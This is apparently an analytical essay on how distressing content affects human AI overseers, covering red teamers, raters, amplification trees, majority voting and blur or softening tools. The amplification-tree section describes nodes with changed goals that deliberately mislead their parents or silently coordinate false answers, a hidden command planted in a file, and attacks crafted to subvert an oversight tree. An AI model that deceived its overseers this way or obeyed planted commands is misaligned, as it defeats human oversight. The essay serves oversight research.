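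Pendse and colleagues support their argument mainly with evidence from other activities. American veterans who had killed people in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen. Some professional actors have begun to confuse their characters' thoughts with their own. The closest comparison is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. These signs were weaker but still present when she communicated only by text.

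These comparisons make the risk plausible but don't show how large it is. A red teamer hurts nobody, often chooses the subject and may be pleased to find a flaw before a criminal does. The paper also overstates the evidence on moderators. It says 93.1% of those in the 2024 survey by Spence and colleagues had moderate to severe distress, but that figure seems to include everyone outside the healthy range.

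### Measurements of mood and sleep

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) includes an early survey of reviewers' mood. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks on language models from about 300 people, then had reviewers read 1,000 of the transcripts and rate how the work made them feel, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average ratings were 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for afraid and 1.73 for attentive, and several reviewers said they enjoyed the work.

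Pendse and colleagues cite this as evidence that red teamers felt positive about red teaming, but the survey covered only people who reviewed the transcripts. Answering was optional, and 15 people gave 49 responses. The reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, earned at least $20 an hour with no quota, and chatted with the researchers every day. The survey suggests that reading hostile text under good conditions doesn't upset people much, but it can't show how the red teamers felt.

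The survey by Zhang and colleagues included only nine red teamers. They spent a median of 15 hours a week exposed to content, while 61% of the whole sample spent 30 to 40 hours reviewing or generating it. Eight worked with hate speech and eight with self-harm. Four also did both moderation and labeling, so any symptoms they had might come from those jobs.

Across all 67 people, sleep was between fair and good on average, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People with more weekly exposure slept worse (*r* = 0.36), as did those who worked longer without a break (*r* = 0.43). These correlations explain about 13% and 18% of the variation in sleep quality. Long hours might harm sleep whatever the content, and without a comparison group the survey can't separate the effect of the hours from that of the content.

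### What do task designers tell workers?

The person who designs a crowdwork task largely determines whether workers meet disturbing material unprepared. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 task designers for 60 to 90 minutes each. Sixteen worked in industry and seven in universities, and all but one were in the United States. Seventeen had designed tasks involving hate speech, and nine had used violent or graphic content.

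The designers mostly relied on their own judgment about what to disclose. One assumed that crowdworkers had already seen so much online that the content would hardly shock them. Another worked out a threshold of harm with colleagues. Some thought an honest task description was enough warning. One added keywords such as "toxicity", and another warned that the task could provoke "fear and depression". Some companies had guidelines, but one designer said that nobody would face consequences for ignoring them.

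Much of the disagreement was about data quality. Some designers feared that a detailed warning would influence workers' answers or discourage people from taking part. One did not use a platform's filter for workers who had agreed to see sensitive material, because the study needed people who would react to it. Others believed that unprepared workers do worse work. One had noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly, and suspected that some workers were trying not to think about painful memories.

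Task designers may not hear about much of the harm to workers. One stopped asking for feedback, believing that workers exaggerated their complaints. Another noticed that people who quit early never reached the feedback form. Some workers also lost their pay if they quit. The labels may therefore come disproportionately from people who were less bothered by the material or who needed the money more.

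Most of the designers worked in universities, research or small organizations, so their practices may differ from those of large labeling companies. *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) reports on separate design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and 3 platform representatives. Workers wanted clear, specific warnings, but designers again worried that too much detail would deter people.

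### When AI does the first reading

No company could have people read every worrying conversation, so software has to choose which ones reviewers see. Roughly 560,000 ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Reading one conversation a week from each of them would take 1,120 full-time reviewers, if each reviewer read 100 conversations a day. A former OpenAI reviewer called Sarah told Pulitzer Center that the work used to feel like reading people's diaries for a living.

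Screening makes a reviewer's queue much more disturbing. Let $s$ be the share of all conversations that are disturbing, $r$ the share of those that the software flags, and $f$ the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. The disturbing share of the reviewer's queue is

$$\frac{rs}{rs + f(1-s)}$$

Suppose one conversation in a thousand is disturbing, and the software flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. About 8% of the flagged conversations will be disturbing, so someone who reads 100 of them a day would see about eight disturbing ones, compared with one every ten days if she read conversations at random.

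Screening can reduce or increase the amount of disturbing material people read, depending on what they would have read without it. If they would have read all of a million conversations, screening cuts the total to about 11,000 but the number of disturbing ones only from 1,000 to 900. If they would instead have read 11,000 chosen at random, they would have seen only about 11 disturbing ones, and screening raises that number to 900.

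Companies could also let software decide the obvious cases and send people only the doubtful ones. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) studied automated labeling of hostile comments about immigrants, partly to spare human annotators. The AI models confidently mislabeled some criticism of immigration policy as hostile to immigrants. The paper recommends that people review flagged items, especially on topics where humans and AI often disagree. Reviewers might then see fewer vicious comments and more political arguments that are hard to classify, which would make the work less upsetting but more difficult.

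It is unclear how much of the first reading AI now does. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about three per working day, but people may have read hundreds of conversations for each one. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans a Community Safety Report for 2027, which might give a fuller picture. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new tool to detect abuse material, so more of that first reading may become automatic.

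Automation could also make red teaming more like content moderation. If software writes the attacks and people only check the results, they no longer have to play a malicious user.

### Which findings from moderation should carry over?

Rates of distress among moderators are a poor guide to rates among AI workers. Raters often read text, much of it harmless. But red teamers may see as much distressing material as moderators do. They spend a median of 15 hours a week red teaming, which is about the same as the three hours a day that moderators in the survey by Gauthier and colleagues spent on distressing material, although not everything a red teamer reads is distressing.

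Experiments with violent films are most relevant to people who test image and video models. Text may be less disturbing, as one of the mock-jury experiments suggests, but emotional wording still led to more logical errors in Blanchette's experiments.

Research finds that stress impairs working memory mainly in demanding tasks, so it should affect expert raters more than moderators. Each mistake is also a larger share of an expert's work. If one intrusive memory a day spoils one judgment, a moderator who handles 1,000 items a day gets an extra 0.1% wrong, while a rater who judges 20 long answers gets an extra 5% wrong. The true difference is probably smaller, because the rater may have time to recover and reread the answer.

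Not all raters have that time. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the work accurately. If stress does the most damage under time pressure, these workers are at greater risk than Katya was when she had hours for each task. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, so many might also struggle to get treatment.

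The shift in thresholds that Levari and colleagues found could well apply to people who read flagged conversations, because screening makes harmful items more common in their queue. The effect of repetition on belief could also apply to raters.

No study appears to have measured how accurately AI overseers judge after seeing disturbing material. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud" judgment. One task designer noticed that workers gave vague answers after poor warnings. These could be a sign of distress, but the workers might also have been annoyed and wanted to finish quickly.

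Reviewers disagree so much about ordinary red-teaming transcripts that measuring accuracy with them would be difficult. Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers whether each attack had succeeded and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.55 on a yes-or-no version of the question, and 0.49 when the attacker's own rating was included. Attackers may have rated differently because playing the role affected their judgment, or because they knew better what the attack was meant to achieve.

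## What would one distressed overseer do to an amplification tree?

A rater who misjudges a chatbot's reply because she is upset spoils one label among thousands. In an amplification tree, nodes build on the answers from the nodes below them, and every node is a copy or model of the same person. Distress might therefore do more damage in a tree than in a team of raters, unless calmer nodes higher up catch the mistakes. Nobody appears to have tested this by putting disturbing material through a tree, so the best evidence is indirect. Much of it comes from research on voting among AI models.

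### How a bad answer travels

Suppose the file on server 3 that holds the extortion note also contains a hidden command to download a program. The node that reads the file, shaken by the photographs of the hostage, misses the command and replies that the file is unpleasant but harmless. Its parent sees only that reply, so it reports that server 3 is clean, and the top node focuses its defense on the other machines.

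The node might instead refuse to read on. This probably does less harm, because the parent knows something is missing and can ask a different question. But a careless parent might take the refusal to mean there was nothing to report. If the parent asks another copy to read the same file, that copy will probably refuse too.

Or the node might quote the note in its reply, and then the parent has to read it as well. If the parent repeats the threat in five follow-up questions, five more copies read it. Let $r$ be the average number of further nodes to which each reader passes the note. If $r$ is below 1, the expected number of readers, including the first, is

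$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

The expected number of readers is two when $r$ is 0.5 and ten when $r$ is 0.9. If $r$ is above 1, the expected number keeps growing until the last level of the tree.

Wrong answers can be stopped before they reach the top of the tree. If each node above a mistake has an even chance of stopping it, either by noticing it or by not relying on that answer, a mistake nine levels down has a 1 in 512 chance of reaching the top. However, large trees contain more rare inputs. If each of the roughly 1,100 disturbing questions in the ten-level tree described earlier had a 15% chance of a wrong answer, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one mistake reached the top.

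The even chance that a parent stops a mistake is only a guess. A parent that hasn't seen the photographs can think about the answer calmly, but it has much less information than the node that saw them. Both nodes are also the same person, so the parent may overlook whatever that person usually overlooks.

The parent can also go wrong by combining several answers as if they were independent. Suppose five nodes read the note and each reports that the threat is real, and the parent thinks such a report is three times as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't. Five independent reports would multiply the odds of a real threat by 243, but if all five are the same frightened reaction, they should multiply the odds by only 3. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that existing oversight schemes, including amplification, have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers whose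 errors are correlated.

### Worse reasoning or different goals?

A distressed overseer is still trying to do the job. Their mistakes are not deliberate, and some will look odd enough for the overseer at the parent node to question.

Most discussion of dangerous inputs to amplification trees has been about a different problem, in which a node's goals change. One example is the researcher who complies with an apparently proven threat of torture, and another would be someone converted by a political argument. Such a node may deliberately mislead its parent, and it knows how the parent thinks because the parent is a copy of the person it used to be.

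A converted node might need only a short reply to pass the argument to its parent. It doesn't have to fit a whole ideology into one line if that line makes the parent ask a question whose answer takes the argument further. The node could also start searching for passages that would convert others, which is much more dangerous than coming across one by chance. If several copies have read the same threat, they may all decide to give the same false answer without communicating, and their agreement would look like confirmation to the parent.

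A node can depart from its task without anything having gone wrong with it. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the node knows that answering "42" will save the world. A faithful imitation of a decent person would answer "42". Similarly, if the extortion note says that the hostage will die unless the reader reports the file as harmless, a node might report it as harmless out of compassion. A frightened node and one that had missed the hidden command could give the same answer, and the parent couldn't tell them apart.

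The experiments on stress and emotional material are better evidence for impaired reasoning than the experiments on free will are for changed goals. But a single node with changed goals could do far more damage than an upset one, so the weaker evidence isn't a good reason to ignore the risk of changed goals.

### Fresh copies and a tired exemplar

In the idealized tree, each copy starts in the same state, works for a few hours on one question and stops. It doesn't work long enough to develop post-traumatic symptoms or become hardened to violence, which would take months. A shock also can't impair its judgment on later questions, because it answers only one. Only text passes from one node to another.

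Most of the research on moderators and investigators therefore has little bearing on what happens inside the tree, since it covers people who have done the work for months or years. The experiments on acute stress and violent films are more relevant because they test people within minutes or hours of exposure, and the effects in those experiments are mostly small.

In the toy experiments by Christiano and his co-authors, the stand-in for the exemplar supplied 6,000 to 24,000 decisions per problem. A person who spent ten minutes on each decision and worked 40 hours a week would need 25 to 100 weeks to do the same, and realistic tasks would need more decisions. If one question in a hundred were disturbing, the exemplar would read 60 to 240 of them. A moderator sees far more, but the exemplar's exposure would be spread over long enough for habits and thresholds to shift.

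The order of training could make such a shift worse, because the hardest questions come last. If the exemplar gradually becomes more lenient, the final model learns mainly from the most lenient period, and every copy starts with that threshold. The person might recover after a few months away, but the model would keep the threshold until somebody retrained it.

### Would a model learn to imitate distress?

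The ideal machine that paulfchristiano describes would, since it imitates the exemplar perfectly, bad answers included.

A real model learns only what it can predict from its training examples, so the source of the distress matters. If the exemplar regularly gives worse answers to questions that contain gruesome details, the model can learn that connection. It doesn't need to represent anything like fear, because both the details and the worse answers appear in its training examples.

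Distress left over from an earlier question is harder to learn, provided the model receives each question separately. Suppose the exemplar would answer a question correctly 90% of the time when calm and 85% of the time just after a shock, and one question in twenty follows a shock. The model's input doesn't show whether a shock came first, so the model learns the average, 89.75%. If developers have it give the most likely answer, it will answer correctly despite the exemplar's leftover distress.

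If the exemplar never sees disturbing material during training, the model's response to such material is less clear. The model might give calm answers, since its training includes no other kind from this person. But a language model already trained on a great deal of human writing will have learned from many descriptions of people panicking, and it might predict that the exemplar would panic too. Keeping disturbing material out of training therefore protects the exemplar but doesn't guarantee that the model will answer calmly.

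Checking the model's answers may not reveal the problem, especially if the exemplar is also the reviewer. Someone who misses the command because of the photographs would probably approve an answer that misses it for the same reason.

### Five reviewers compared with five copies

Asking several reviewers and taking the majority answer is an obvious way to catch mistakes. Suppose each reviewer gets 15% of yes-or-no questions wrong, which is roughly what the earlier conversion gave for someone under stress who normally gets 10% wrong. If five reviewers err independently, the chance that at least three are wrong is

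$$10(0.15)^3(0.85)^2 + 5(0.15)^4(0.85) + (0.15)^5 \approx 0.027$$

If five overseers make errors independently, and each is wrong 15% of the time, their majority is wrong about 2.7% of the time. Five copies of one person who all react to a passage in the same way are either all right or all wrong, so their majority is still wrong 15% of the time, and paying for the four extra copies doesn't improve accuracy.

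Real copies might fall somewhere in between. Suppose they react identically to a share $\rho$ of passages and independently to the rest. Their errors then have a correlation of $\rho$, and the majority of five is wrong with probability $0.15\rho + 0.027(1-\rho)$.

*Model Capability Dominates*, on AI models that enter mathematics competitions, gives a useful formula for how many independent votes a group of $N$ is worth:

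$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses this formula to calculate that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only 2.6 independent attempts. The table shows both calculations for five copies.

| Correlation | Effective votes from five copies | Majority of five wrong | Majority of very many copies wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.7% | Almost never |
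| 0.3 | 2.3 | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Adding copies helps less and less. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proves a more general version of this. In a group whose errors stay positively correlated, which the paper compares to an echo chamber, the share of voters who are right keeps varying no matter how many voters there are.

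Different people share biases too, such as the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues studied, so a human panel would be wrong more than 2.7% of the time. But even with a correlation of 0.1 between members' errors, a panel of five would be wrong only 3.9% of the time.

### How similar are the mistakes of AI models?

Even separate AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

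*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found still more agreement, with failing models choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the vote included weaker models and nobody knows in advance which model is best. Still, on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right, so voting often discarded a correct answer.

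Copies of one exemplar would presumably have even more in common than models from different companies. Giving the copies different instructions may not help much. *Model Capability Dominates* rejects the intuitive remedy of assigning a different reasoning strategy to each attempt, such as trying small cases first or working backwards.

However, repeated attempts by a single model can vary enough for voting to work well. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. The paper explains that different attempts failed at different steps. Mathematics problems also have many possible wrong answers, so mistaken attempts tend to give different answers while correct ones agree. Whether a file is harmless is a question with only one wrong answer, so all the copies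 that make a mistake will agree with each other.

None of this research involved distress, so it is unknown how strongly errors correlate among copies upset by the same passage. An overall error rate of 15% could mean that each copy has a 15% chance of error on every passage, in which case voting helps, or that all the copies fail on the same 15% of passages, in which case it doesn't. Developers could find out by asking the model the same disturbing questions many times and checking whether it gets the same ones wrong each time.

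### Is the danger rare trick inputs or ordinary moods?

One objection is that the "human" in a tree could be a research group with rules, software and outside advisers, rather than a single person. The model would then learn to imitate the group. This would probably help, because a colleague can take over if one member is too upset to read the file carefully, and a rule can require a second look before anyone calls a file harmless.

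If five independent people with a 15% error rate vote within a node, the node is wrong 2.7% of the time. But a second copy of the node contains the same five people, so it may well fail on the same passages. The members of a group can also share a bias, as may have happened in the Israeli child protection committees whose members had received threats.

Another objection is that writers have concentrated on the wrong kind of input, namely rare strings of text that take over a reader's mind, much as flashing lights can cause a seizure. Such a string would spread poorly through a tree, because each node writes its own questions and replies, and a small change in wording might destroy the effect. A pattern spreads better if people tend to restore it when it weakens. Sad text may be such a pattern, since a node that reads a despairing answer writes a slightly despairing one itself, and the next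 node does the same.

If this is right, the main danger from distressing content might be a mood that spreads through the tree. That would only require a person who tends to write gloomily after reading something gloomy, with no enemy or clever argument involved. But good habits could spread too, with careful answers encouraging careful questions. Moods that arise by accident may also be easier to remove, since a small change to the instructions might stop them from spreading. How much any of this matters depends on how deep the tree is and how quickly people pick up the mood, and nobody has measured either effect in a real tree.

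Hostile outsiders are more worrying. Even if a tree avoids dangerous searches of its own, it could receive a message that someone designed with a powerful AI system. The message might look innocent to the node that reads it but lead that node to ask a question that harms another node. Developers could use the tree before AI-assisted attackers have access to it, but that would be hard to arrange for a tree that defends servers, because attackers write some of the files it has to read.

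When harmful ideas turn up by accident, it is reasonable to hope that safeguards will improve faster than the danger as trees grow, because designers work on the problem deliberately. This argument doesn't work for attacks, because attackers also act deliberately.

### Does human judgment fail in unfamiliar conditions?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, argues more broadly that people may behave sensibly only within a fairly small range of situations and judge badly outside it. Machine learning models often fail when conditions differ from those in training. For example, a model that learns to find bone tumors in X-rays from one hospital may rely on the tint of that hospital's images and be useless at another. Dai sees no reason to expect human values and judgment to be free of this weakness.

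One of his examples is a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious. People have no experience to help them judge whether they may switch it off, or whether it matters that an identical copy is running elsewhere. Dai also worries that AI systems could produce moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong, even while sincerely trying to help. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, his more recent list of neglected problems, still includes unfamiliar conditions and manipulation by AI.

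Critics reply that people, unlike today's machine learning models, can notice that a situation is strange and reason about it explicitly. Human reasoning has worked well in fields far removed from the conditions in which it evolved, such as modern physics. Dai agrees that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons toward a conclusion they already want, and a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other.

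Another critic asked what it would mean for a person's values to be wrong about a completely alien situation, since those values may be the only standard. This is a serious difficulty for questions about conscious game characters. It matters less for most of an overseer's work, such as checking whether a file contains a hidden command, because the answer doesn't depend on the overseer's values.

If Dai is right that explicit reasoning is what protects people in strange situations, distress matters more than the laboratory effects alone suggest, because anything that weakens reasoning is most harmful in those situations. Most people could still reason under stress alone, but its effect could combine with that of an unfamiliar question, and oversight schemes may produce such questions unintentionally. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that AI systems trained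 to debate might put mostly strange questions to the human judge. Developers can at least see which questions their system asks.

Dai thinks explicit reasoning might eventually reach the right answer if people have enough time and can talk things over with friendly people. But a node has only a few hours, and it can talk only to copies of itself unless the exemplar is a group or can consult outsiders.

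## Does blurring or rewording the material protect reviewers and keep them accurate?

Developers could blur the photographs in the extortion note before the exemplar opens it. She would still have to decide whether the file is harmless, but she wouldn't see the hostage's injuries clearly. Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) proposed this for image moderators. They wanted to blur a picture enough to remove fine detail but leave it recognizable enough to judge. Software can similarly replace an insult in text with a milder phrase.

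Blurring and rewording work only if the details that upset a reviewer aren't the ones she needs for her decision. A gray rectangle over the whole picture would protect her completely, but she would have to guess. A useful test therefore has to measure both distress and accuracy.

### Blur and grayscale at Google

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested blur and grayscale with professional moderators working on Google's real review queues. The moderators saw unaltered images for two weeks, then saw images in grayscale (76 people) or blurred (37 people) for another two weeks. They could restore the original when they needed it.

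The mood questionnaire gave separate scores for pleasant feelings, such as being attentive, and unpleasant ones, such as being upset. Pleasant feelings rose with grayscale and fell with blur, which moderators found frustrating to work with. Neither format changed unpleasant feelings, though the groups were probably too small to reveal a modest change.

Everyone saw the ordinary images first, so milder images in the second fortnight could also have raised the scores. The moderators who used grayscale still flagged the most violent and extreme images effectively, but those are the easy cases. Color is more likely to matter for borderline images.

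### Fixed and adjustable blur

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) compared six ways of showing images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. Each worker sorted nine images into categories such as "sex and nudity", "graphic content" and "safe". Some workers saw images with a fixed blur. Others started with a strong blur and could reduce it with a slider, click to uncover a small area permanently, or hover the mouse over an area to uncover it briefly.

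| Display | Accuracy compared with plain images | Would feel "emotionally drained" by this work |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur with slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to uncover | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to uncover | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

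With fixed blur, each worker made about one extra mistake in nine images at the medium level and more than two at the strong level. Workers' accuracy with the three adjustable displays didn't differ significantly from accuracy with plain images, and no display made people significantly slower.

A medium blur that a reviewer can't remove would add more mistakes than it prevented, even if it removed all of her stress. By the rough conversion used earlier, stress might add two to four mistakes in every hundred items. This comparison is approximate because the tasks differ. Das and colleagues also excluded ambiguous images, which are presumably harder to judge through a blur, so the loss of accuracy in real work may be larger.

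Hovering seems to protect reviewers while keeping them accurate, and Das and colleagues recommend it. Workers who used it scored significantly lower on emotional exhaustion than those who saw plain images. But the groups were small. The percentages work out to 12 of 30 people with plain images who expected to feel drained, compared with 7 of 38 with hovering. They were also imagining how a whole job would feel after a task of about 14 minutes. None of the adjustable displays changed how many unpleasant feelings people reported right afterwards, although the slider increased pleasant ones.

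It is also unclear how much hovering reduced what people saw, because the researchers counted clicks and mouse movements but did not measure how much of each picture people uncovered. A worker who sweeps the mouse across the whole image will be as accurate as anyone else because she has seen all of it, a piece at a time.

### A larger test finds no benefit

The best evidence on distress comes from two experiments by the Flinders University group that had earlier tested whether having to judge images makes viewing them worse. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) showed people 32 images, 24 of them negative, such as pictures of dead bodies, torture and cruelty to animals. Participants decided which rule, if any, each image broke, using a set of rules modeled on Facebook's. They rated their mood and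 anxiety before and after. Then they read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key each time they had an intrusion.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 309 people to see plain, grayscale or blurred images. The task worsened mood and raised anxiety by about the same amount in all three groups. The researchers calculated that these results were roughly 17 to 25 times as likely if the format made no difference as if it did.

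Neither format reduced intrusions. People who saw blurred images had 42% more intrusions than people who saw plain ones, with an interval from 6% fewer to 112% more. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that blurring causes intrusions, but the interval makes a large benefit unlikely. All three groups found their intrusions about equally vivid, unwanted and distressing.

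Real moderators can often choose a format, and having a choice might help by itself. In the second experiment, 365 people chose a format before starting. About 70% chose plain images, 16% grayscale and 14% blur. Half of those who chose plain images said they wanted to judge accurately.

People who chose grayscale or blur became just as anxious as the others and had about as many intrusions (8.8 in five minutes, compared with 9.2). Their unpleasant feelings rose slightly less, by 0.18 standard deviations, but the interval runs from 0.40 less to 0.04 more, so the difference may be due to chance. They also found their intrusions more distressing than the others did.

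That last result probably reflects who chose the modified images. People who are easily upset by gore have more reason to blur it, and may find the memories more distressing either way. This self-selection could also hide a benefit, because sensitive people who ended up no more anxious than everyone else might have done worse with unmodified images. The first experiment is better evidence because it assigned images at random, and it found no benefit.

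### Imagining the details, or recognizing them

Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that people imagine whatever the blur or grayscale hides. A viewer who sees a blurred figure on the ground may picture a corpse when the person is only asleep. In the first experiment, people who saw blurred images rated their effort to imagine the details at an average of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 4. People who saw grayscale images rated their effort to imagine the colors at 2.8.

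The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this is limited. They asked the two groups different questions, and people who saw plain images had no missing details to imagine. In the second experiment, everyone rated how vivid the images were in their minds afterwards. The modified images were about half a standard deviation less vivid than the plain ones, so imagination had not fully replaced what was missing.

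A simpler explanation is that people could tell what they were looking at. Mastria, Codispoti and colleagues (2024), in *Subjective Affective Responses to Natural Scenes Require Understanding, Not Spatial Frequency Bands*, showed 15 volunteers pictures that kept only coarse shapes, only fine lines or something in between. After each picture, the volunteers rated their feelings and described what they had seen. Attacks and injuries affected the ratings only when people described them correctly. The coarseness of the remaining detail mattered much less.

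This makes blurring less useful when a reviewer has to say what a picture shows. A moderator deciding whether a photograph shows a corpse has to recognize the corpse, and recognizing it may be what upsets her. Blurring could still help with other questions, such as whether the caption names the right city.

Blur may also hide violence more than it hides ordinary scenes. When Mastria and colleagues blurred pictures down to fairly coarse shapes, people misidentified unpleasant pictures in 36 of 90 viewings and neutral ones in 6 of 90. Each picture appeared for less than a second, so a reviewer with more time would do better, and the study counted mistaking an attack for an injury as an error. But if the difference holds in real work, blurring would cause more missed violations than false alarms.

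Heavier changes do dampen some reactions. In *Effects of Picture Size Reduction and Blurring on Emotional Engagement*, De Cesarei and Codispoti (2010) blurred or shrank pictures for 40 volunteers and measured sweating, ratings and how hard people blinked at a sudden noise. People normally blink harder while looking at something threatening. Both changes reduced the sweating that emotional pictures caused, but neither altered the effect on blinking. On a nine-point scale of emotional intensity, pictures of mutilated bodies averaged 6.2 intact, 5.8 with the heavier blur and 4.9 when shrunk to an eighth of their size. Reviewers might therefore be better off seeing small pictures first rather than blurred ones, though this experiment didn't test how well people could judge them.

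Removing color probably helps with some emotions more than others. Sato, Muranaka and Motoyoshi found that removing color made 100 images less disgusting but left them about as frightening (*Color modulates disgust on surfaces, but not fear in scenes*). Codispoti, De Cesarei and Ferrari found that it didn't change the brain's electrical response to emotional pictures (*The influence of color on emotional perception of natural scenes*, 2012). However, *The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images* reports stronger reactions to both pleasant and unpleasant images when they were in color.

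Grayscale could also change how strict reviewers are. According to *Distinct effects of contrast and color on subjective rating of fearfulness*, color shifts the point at which people call a scene frightening without changing how well they tell frightening scenes from others. A company that switched its reviewers to grayscale might therefore remove more or fewer images, even if the material it received stayed the same. But if color photographs lead mock jurors to convict by disgusting them, grayscale might help reviewers whose decisions shouldn't depend on disgust.

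### Could expectations explain the earlier benefits?

Lewitzka and colleagues suspect that the Google moderators felt better partly because they expected to. The moderators knew the images had changed and could compare them with those from the previous two weeks. People in the first Flinders experiment saw only one format and didn't know that anyone thought it might help.

Expectation could plausibly explain why grayscale helped, but not why the Google moderators' pleasant feelings fell with blur. It also predicts that people who choose a protective format will feel better, but in the second Flinders experiment their mood and anxiety were not reliably better. The researchers suggest that a single choice at the start may not give people much sense of control, whereas the workers with a slider could adjust every image.

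Making footage look like a cartoon may protect reviewers better than blur or grayscale. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* tested six techniques on people moderating videos and found that the cartoon effect significantly reduced their negative emotions. It removes texture and realism but can still show who did what to whom. It may also remove the small marks that distinguish a real injury from stage makeup.

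### Why the Flinders accuracy scores are high

Blur and grayscale did not appear to reduce accuracy in the Flinders experiments. In the first, people flagged an average of 13.4 to 13.6 of the 14 clearest violations, or about 96% to 97%, depending on the format. In the second, the averages were all close to 13.6.

The design made a different result hard to detect. The researchers excluded anyone who misjudged more than three of those 14 images and, in the first experiment, anyone who misjudged even one of the eight harmless images. These two rules removed 55 of the 369 participants. If blur made some people careless or confused, the rules would have removed many of them from the comparison.

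The images were also easy to recognize. The researchers asked 22 people to describe them at various levels of blur, then replaced the images people got wrong or changed the amount of blur, which ended up at only 10% to 20%. They chose the 14 clear violations because more than 93% of earlier viewers had flagged them across the different formats. These choices were sensible for a study of distress, since people who can't tell what an image shows aren't really moderating it. But they make a loss of accuracy very hard to detect, and they don't show whether a heavier blur would have reduced distress.

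A fair test would keep everyone's answers, include borderline images with agreed answers and use several strengths of blur. One of the ten less clear images in the Flinders set, for example, showed a knife at someone's throat with no visible wound, which some people would call torture and others wouldn't. A blur strong enough to hide a small cut could lead reviewers to misjudge such an image.

### Softening hate speech

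Text upsets people through its meaning, so it can still upset them when part of it is hidden. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a tool that covers the target of a hateful comment, such as "women", and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones. For example, it changed a comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall" into one blaming them for an "embarrassing moment".

They tested it on 80 people, most of them with no experience as moderators, in four groups of 20. Each person decided whether to delete or keep 100 comments from Korean news sites, half of them labeled as hate speech in an existing dataset. One group saw the original comments with the target and offensive phrases marked. A second group saw the comments with the target covered, and a third saw them with softer wording. The last group saw both changes and could click to reveal the originals.

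| Result | Original | Target hidden | Wording softened | Both, with originals on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Hate speech deleted | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Harmless comments deleted | 4% | 4% | 7% | 13% |
| Minutes taken | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |
| Fall in mood score | 10.1 | 8.0 | 10.2 | 10.7 |
| Rise in fatigue score | 6.5 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.8 |

Park and colleagues highlight that recall, the share of hate speech deleted, was highest in the group with both changes, but the difference between groups wasn't statistically significant. The paper doesn't list how many harmless comments people deleted. Because half the comments were harmless, we can calculate that number from the other two figures. On average, the group with both changes missed about 14 or 15 hateful comments and wrongly deleted six or seven harmless ones, while the group with the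 originals missed 19 and wrongly deleted two. Each group made about 21 mistakes, so if the tool had any effect, it made people stricter but no better at telling hateful comments from harmless ones.

One participant who saw softened wording said she had deleted many comments by "imagining the worst-case scenario". Lewitzka and colleagues suspect that people who look at blurred pictures do the same, and here the habit would lead to more deletions. Differences between individuals were also far larger than differences between the groups. Among participants who saw the original comments, one deleted 5% of the hate speech and another deleted 98%.

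Mood and fatigue got worse in every group, with no significant differences between groups. A study with groups of 20 can reliably detect only very large effects, of about 0.9 standard deviations, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The group with the target hidden had the smallest changes in mood and fatigue, but also the lowest accuracy.

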